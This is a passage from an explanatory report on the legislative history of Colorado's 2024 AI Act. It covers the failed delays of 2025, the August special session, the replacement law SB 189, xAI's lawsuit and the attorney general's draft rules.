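They chose SB 322, a bill about how the attorney general manages consumer protection claims. The 2024 Act was also a consumer protection law that the attorney general enforced, so they could argue that the two measures belonged together if they adjusted the bill's title. Representative Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor, agreed to try.

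### The night of 6 May

House members had to give SB 322 preliminary approval before midnight on Tuesday to leave time for the final votes on Wednesday. At about 10:20 p.m., the House majority leader, Monica Duran, got permission to limit debate to one hour. Representative William Lindstedt then introduced the delay, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2025), The Sum & Substance, and the Denver Post report reprinted as GovTech's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025). The Denver Post report adds that Bird spoke in support, but Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) reports that Bird introduced the delay.

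Lindstedt's amendment, L.005, would have delayed the main developer and deployer duties until 1 January 2027. The duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system would still have taken effect on 1 February 2026, but companies would also have had to tell them that the system was the "principal basis" for a consequential decision. Read literally, this would have required a shop to falsely tell customers this about its customer service chatbot. The drafters probably meant to limit the duty to systems that made such decisions.

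Lindstedt argued that schools, businesses and members of Congress had all asked legislators to get the rules right. He did not want to return later in the year for the same debate. But legislators did return that August, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which moved the start date to 30 June 2026, lists him among its sponsors.

Titone answered that negotiators could work through the summer and autumn and have a new bill ready in January. She said companies had already had plenty of time to prepare and had begun calling legislators in alarm only after Rodriguez killed SB 318. She added that if legislators kept giving companies more time, the companies would try to repeal the law.

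She offered her own amendment to delay the Act until 14 April 2026, but the House rejected it. Her ally Yara Zokaie, another Democrat, won an amendment replacing SB 322's safety clause, which would have protected the bill from a referendum, with a petition clause that let voters challenge it. If the new clause followed the one in SB 318, a successful petition would have suspended the bill until the November 2026 election. The 2024 Act would have taken effect in the meantime, defeating the purpose of the delay.

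The House approved SB 322, with Lindstedt's delay, by voice vote after 11:30 p.m. But members had debated the bill as a "committee of the whole", and the House still had to adopt that committee's report, which members can try to amend. Duran moved to end debate and block further amendments, which would have stopped Titone's filibuster, but lost by 30 votes to 34. Democrats held 43 of the 65 seats, so at least a dozen of them must have voted against their majority leader.

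Zokaie had several amendments ready. One, the Colorado General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2025), would have changed the report to show that SB 322 had lost. Titone spoke slowly on them until 11:59 p.m., when Duran interrupted her to carry the remaining business over to Wednesday. SB 322 missed its deadline and died. According to Speaker Julie McCluskie, continuing past midnight would have ended the House's session with more than a dozen bills unfinished.

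Even if Titone had stopped talking, the delay might not have become law. SB 322 still needed at least two more votes on Wednesday. The Senate would also have had to accept the delay, because the House had changed a Senate bill. Senate Majority Leader Rodriguez had voted against the same delay on Monday.

### Why Rodriguez gave up on the bill

In their letter, Polis and the other five Democrats blamed a shortage of time. That explains why nobody could repair SB 318 after the hearing, but the bill was late at least partly because earlier talks had stalled. The task force had begun meeting in August 2024. Rodriguez told Colorado Politics that he and the various groups then met twice a week early in the 2025 session, and three times a week as he got close to releasing a draft. They could not settle the last points, so he made "an executive decision" on the text.

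Forseth blamed the technology industry for its internal disagreements. Lobbying records partly support her, since the Colorado Technology Association opposed the bill while TechNet and Google wanted to amend it. But the companies seem to have differed more over tactics than aims. McDermott Will & Emery describes general agreement at the hearing that the bill still covered too many decisions and that its notices were too intrusive.

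The evidence that many opponents preferred a delay to this bill is stronger than the evidence that they wanted repeal. Saunders and Leach both openly asked for a delay. Leach mentioned repeal as one option, and Rodriguez said that some opponents, whom he called "agents of chaos", wanted it. Opposing SB 318 made sense for companies that expected legislators to postpone the Act anyway. But if the delay failed, they would face the full 2024 Act in February 2026, and this was their position when the session ended on 7 May.

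None of this forced Rodriguez to withdraw the bill. The committee's four Democrats voted together on both motions, so he could probably have sent it to the full Senate. He told The Colorado Sun that he was disappointed and that "both sides were not happy with the bill". He may also have had a tactical reason. The Denver Gazette suggested that if the bill had advanced with his short delay, the full Senate might have adopted Baisley's longer one. Withdrawing it kept the February deadline and the pressure on industry to negotiate. Rodriguez did not give this as his reason, but it fits his vote against L.014 and Titone's arguments the next night. Most likely, he would have accepted a weaker law in return for industry's support, but preferred the existing law once it was clear that he would not get that support.

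## What did the August 2025 special session do, and what became of the law?

In the August 2025 special session, legislators delayed the 2024 Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and left the rest of the Act unchanged. Before the new date, they passed a much narrower replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 (SB 189), whose duties begin on 1 January 2027.

### Why Polis put the AI law on the agenda

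Polis called the session mainly to address a state budget gap of about $750 million created by the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the federal tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025. The governor's order of 6 August also asked legislators to consider the AI law's "fiscal and implementation impacts" on businesses, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). This gave Polis a second chance at the delay that Titone had blocked in May.

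Rodriguez did not want to reopen the subject in a session that would last only a few days. He told The Colorado Sun (2025) that he had been ready to work on it all summer and bring a bill in January. He still had a bill ready when legislators met on Thursday 21 August, and so did three sets of rivals:

- **Senate Bill 25B-004 (SB 4)**, from Rodriguez, Titone and Representative Bacon, would have replaced the 2024 Act with disclosure duties and a rule making developers and deployers share liability.
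- **Senate Bill 25B-008**, from the Republican senator Mark Baisley, would have repealed the Act and affirmed that existing consumer protections apply whatever technology a company uses.
- **House Bill 25B-1008**, from the Democrats Michael Carter and William Lindstedt, would have required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI, and would have brought the use of AI under the state's anti-discrimination law.
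- **House Bill 25B-1009** would have limited the Act to employment and public safety and added delays and exemptions, according to Simon (2025), in *Colorado's AI Act*.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025) shows that Baisley began presenting his repeal bill at 3:29 p.m. on the first day of the session and that a Senate committee voted 3 to 2 to kill it at 3:40.

The Carter and Lindstedt bill did better, but only after a House committee voted 8 to 3 on Friday to replace its contents with a delay of the 2024 Act until October 2026 (Wilson, 2025, *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*). Carter, who sat on the Aurora school board, said the district expected to spend $1.5 million complying with the Act. An October start would let schools prepare over the summer. Titone proposed May 2026 instead because she thought a longer delay would leave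 industry no reason to negotiate.

### What SB 4 would have done

SB 4 went further than SB 318 in dismantling the 2024 Act. The bill's introduced text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency* (2025), would have removed companies' duty of reasonable care, the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, and consumers' right to appeal to a person. It relied on disclosure instead.

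An employer using résumé software would first have had to tell applicants the product's name and version, who developed it and at what stage of hiring it would be used. Within 30 days of using the software, the employer would have had to list the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced each applicant's score. These could include health, reliability, location and inferences about groups the applicant belonged to. Applicants could also have seen the data about them and corrected mistakes. The vendor would have had to give the employer an analysis of the risk that the software would violate consumer protection or anti-discrimination law.

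The bill would have covered more decisions than either the 2024 Act or SB 318. It applied whenever a system "made, informed, or influenced" an important decision, even if the system was not a substantial factor. The introduced text had no exemption for small employers, so a ten-person firm that looked even briefly at an automated score might have had to produce the list of twenty characteristics.

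### Why the deal collapsed

A dispute over joint and several liability ended the negotiations. Under this rule, an injured person can collect the full damages from any one of the parties responsible. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 for age discrimination and finds the employer 80% at fault and the software vendor 20%. If each pays only its own share, the vendor owes $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect all $100,000 from the vendor, which must then try to recover $80,000 from the employer and bears the loss if the employer is bankrupt.

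SB 4 would have applied this rule to any violation of law that a deployer's use of a system had "facilitated". Applicants could not have sued over a missing notice, because the bill gave them no right to sue for violations of its own provisions. But the rule would apparently have covered claims under other laws, including the discrimination claims applicants could already bring.

The introduced bill also included a safe harbour that would have let a developer avoid joint liability by proving three things: the deployer had misused the system, the developer had taken every reasonable step to prevent the misuse, and the developer had either forbidden the misuse in its disclosures or neither intended nor been able to foresee it. This would not have helped a vendor whose software discriminated when an employer used it exactly as instructed.

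By Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats were telling colleagues that they had the framework of a deal with consumer advocates and part of the technology industry. According to Simon, Rodriguez had dropped the list of twenty characteristics and offered to delay the law by three months, but then removed the safe harbour during debate on the Senate floor. Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, dates that stage of debate to the same Sunday. Without the safe harbour, a vendor could have had to pay for discrimination caused by a use it had expressly forbidden.

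The deal collapsed on Monday morning. Simon writes that Rodriguez tried to save it by withdrawing the liability amendment, but it was too late. The Colorado Sun also attributes the collapse mainly to liability, though it does not mention the safe harbour.

Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had come together and that only "big tech" had objected. Employers and schools had a reason to like the rule, since it would have made their vendors share the cost of a lawsuit, but business support was probably weaker than Rodriguez suggested. Loren Furman, who led the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, thanked him for allowing more time "instead of pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process".

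### From a rewrite to a new date

On Monday afternoon Rodriguez replaced SB 4's contents with a change of the AI Act's effective date to 30 June 2026. He may have chosen that date because the bill's title had from the start covered measures "effective no later than June 30, 2026", and an October date would have been hard to fit under it. The House had at first voted for 1 October but accepted June. This also allowed the session to end, since legislators had agreed that they could not finish without settling the AI question.

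The bill passed the Senate by 29 votes to 3 and the House by 48 to 14, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). All three senators and twelve of the fourteen representatives who voted no were Democrats, some of whom opposed any delay. Titone removed her name from the bill and urged colleagues to reject it. The legislature adjourned on 26 August, and Polis signed SB 4 two days later.

More than 100 "companies and organizations" hired about 150 lobbyists to work on SB 4, according to an Axios Denver analysis that Simon quotes. The figure does not separate the bill's supporters from its opponents, though Simon treats all 150 lobbyists as industry's. The lobbying troubled even legislators who voted for the delay, including Senator Julie Gonzales, who said that all 35 senators had felt "the stunning brunt of AI leverage".

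Simon considers the session a defeat for the technology companies. They had wanted the law repealed or narrowed, but it survived with every duty intact. They gained a short delay, most of which Rodriguez had already offered. Simon described the outcome as evidence of the law's "resilience" and argued that large changes would become practically impossible as the June deadline approached. Titone told the House that big technology companies "do not want compromise, they do not want any liability".

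Simon described the session's changes correctly but was wrong about what would follow, because legislators replaced the whole law less than nine months later. The delay mattered more than its length suggested because it gave opponents another regular session to rewrite the Act. Titone was right that the talks ended over liability, but she overstated the companies' position when she said they wouldn't accept any. A group that included technology companies' representatives later negotiated a bill under which developers can be liable for their own share of the fault.

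### How SB 189 replaced the Act

On the advice of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Polis convened a working group of technology groups, consumer advocates and others to negotiate outside the legislature. Its meetings were not fully open to the public. The group released a draft in March 2026. Rodriguez introduced a nearly identical bill, SB 189, late on 1 May, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously four days later, according to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026). Titone and Baisley, who had been on opposite sides in 2025, joined as sponsors. Polis signed the bill on 14 May, the day after the session was due to end.

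Rodriguez made only one significant change to the group's draft. The draft would have given companies up to 90 days to correct a violation before the attorney general could sue, which he called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". He cut this to 60 days and made the provision expire in 2030. He was "not happy" that the new law was less comprehensive, and he blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent. Adam Fox, a consumer advocate in the working group, defended the bill as a compromise in which every side had made concessions.

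The table compares SB 318 as introduced with SB 189 as the Senate amended it on 6 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, 2026).

| Subject | SB 318 (2025) | SB 189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | None | None |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, for systems used without meaningful human involvement | None |
| Notices | Detailed notice before the decision, and reasons within 30 days if it is adverse | Brief notice beforehand, which can be a public posting, then an account of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome, with more on request |
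| Appeal or human review | Appeal only over wrong data or unlawful information, and never over competitive decisions | Human review of any adverse outcome that the system materially influenced, if commercially reasonable |
| Liability | Existing discrimination law, with a defence for some violations cured in seven days | Developers and deployers liable for discrimination according to their relative fault, and 60 days to cure violations of the Act's own duties |

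SB 189 is lighter for most companies but stricter in some ways. Under SB 318, an applicant rejected in favor of someone else could not have appealed. Under SB 189, that applicant can request reconsideration by a trained person with authority to overturn the decision, though the employer can refuse if this would not be commercially reasonable. Zweifel-Keegan notes that SB 189 also has no exemption for small employers.

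The liability rule largely settles the August dispute in the developers' favour. In a discrimination suit under state law, each company answers for its own share of the fault, so the vendor in the earlier example would owe $20,000. SB 189 does not itself create joint and several liability. It also protects a developer if a deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or contract for. In return, the bill voids contracts that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, which stops a large vendor from shifting its liability to a small customer.

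It also resolves the bankers' complaint about SB 318. Fraud prevention no longer counts as a consequential decision, so a bank does not have to send notices when its software blocks a suspicious payment.

### The federal government and xAI's lawsuit

Rodriguez also blamed the Trump administration for the weaker bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It named Colorado's law and claimed that the law might force AI models "to produce false results". The order created a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

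Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in federal court in Denver on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 Act. It argued, among other things, that the Act violated free speech by making developers promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), which reproduces the court's docket, quotes the department's main argument that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems by race or sex to remove unequal results. The department also objected that the Act exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity.

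SB 189 omits the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption, the main targets of this argument. The bill's sponsors hoped that repeal would make the lawsuit moot, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026), but the case remained open in mid-November. xAI might still argue that requiring developers to describe their systems' risks and limitations compels them to speak.

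On 27 April, at the request of all the parties in the case, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered Weiser not to investigate or sue over violations of the 2024 Act or of any replacement passed that session. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and its wording does not limit it to xAI. xAI must make that request within 28 days of Weiser adopting final rules. If he adopts them at the end of December, the request would not be due until late January 2027. Unless the court changes its order, companies could ignore SB 189 for at least its first few weeks without risking a state penalty under it.

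### Did the 2024 Act ever apply?

In practice, the Act did not take effect. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in November 2026 that it was "never implemented", and the court order prevented Weiser from enforcing it. Some law firms and news sites were still warning companies in June 2026 to prepare for 30 June, although Polis had signed the replacement in May.

The 6 May text repeals and replaces the 2024 Act only from 1 January 2027, and it does not move the old start date of 30 June. Read literally, it leaves the old duties in force for six months. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, even cites a section of the 2024 Act as a source of its authority. But the court order also covers any violation in those months, so the gap seems to have had no practical effect on state enforcement.

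### The attorney general's draft rules

SB 189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on notices after adverse decisions and on consumers' rights. Weiser's office published a draft on 11 August 2026, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. It does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December.

The new law applies only if a system "materially influences" a decision, so the most important question is what counts as material influence. The August notice offered a strict test, which would count any influence that was more than trivial, and a more lenient one, which would exclude a system's output if independent information played a significantly larger role. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the October draft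 adopted the more lenient test. A recruiter who reads every application and gives the software's score little weight might therefore have no duties to applicants under SB 189. Under SB 318, the recruiter's employer would still have had to send notices unless it qualified for an exemption.

The draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this treats agreement as proof of influence. The objection has some merit, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial other information. The presumption would mainly burden employers that keep poor records.

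Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties they impose. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, a promise that would not bind it later. Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.
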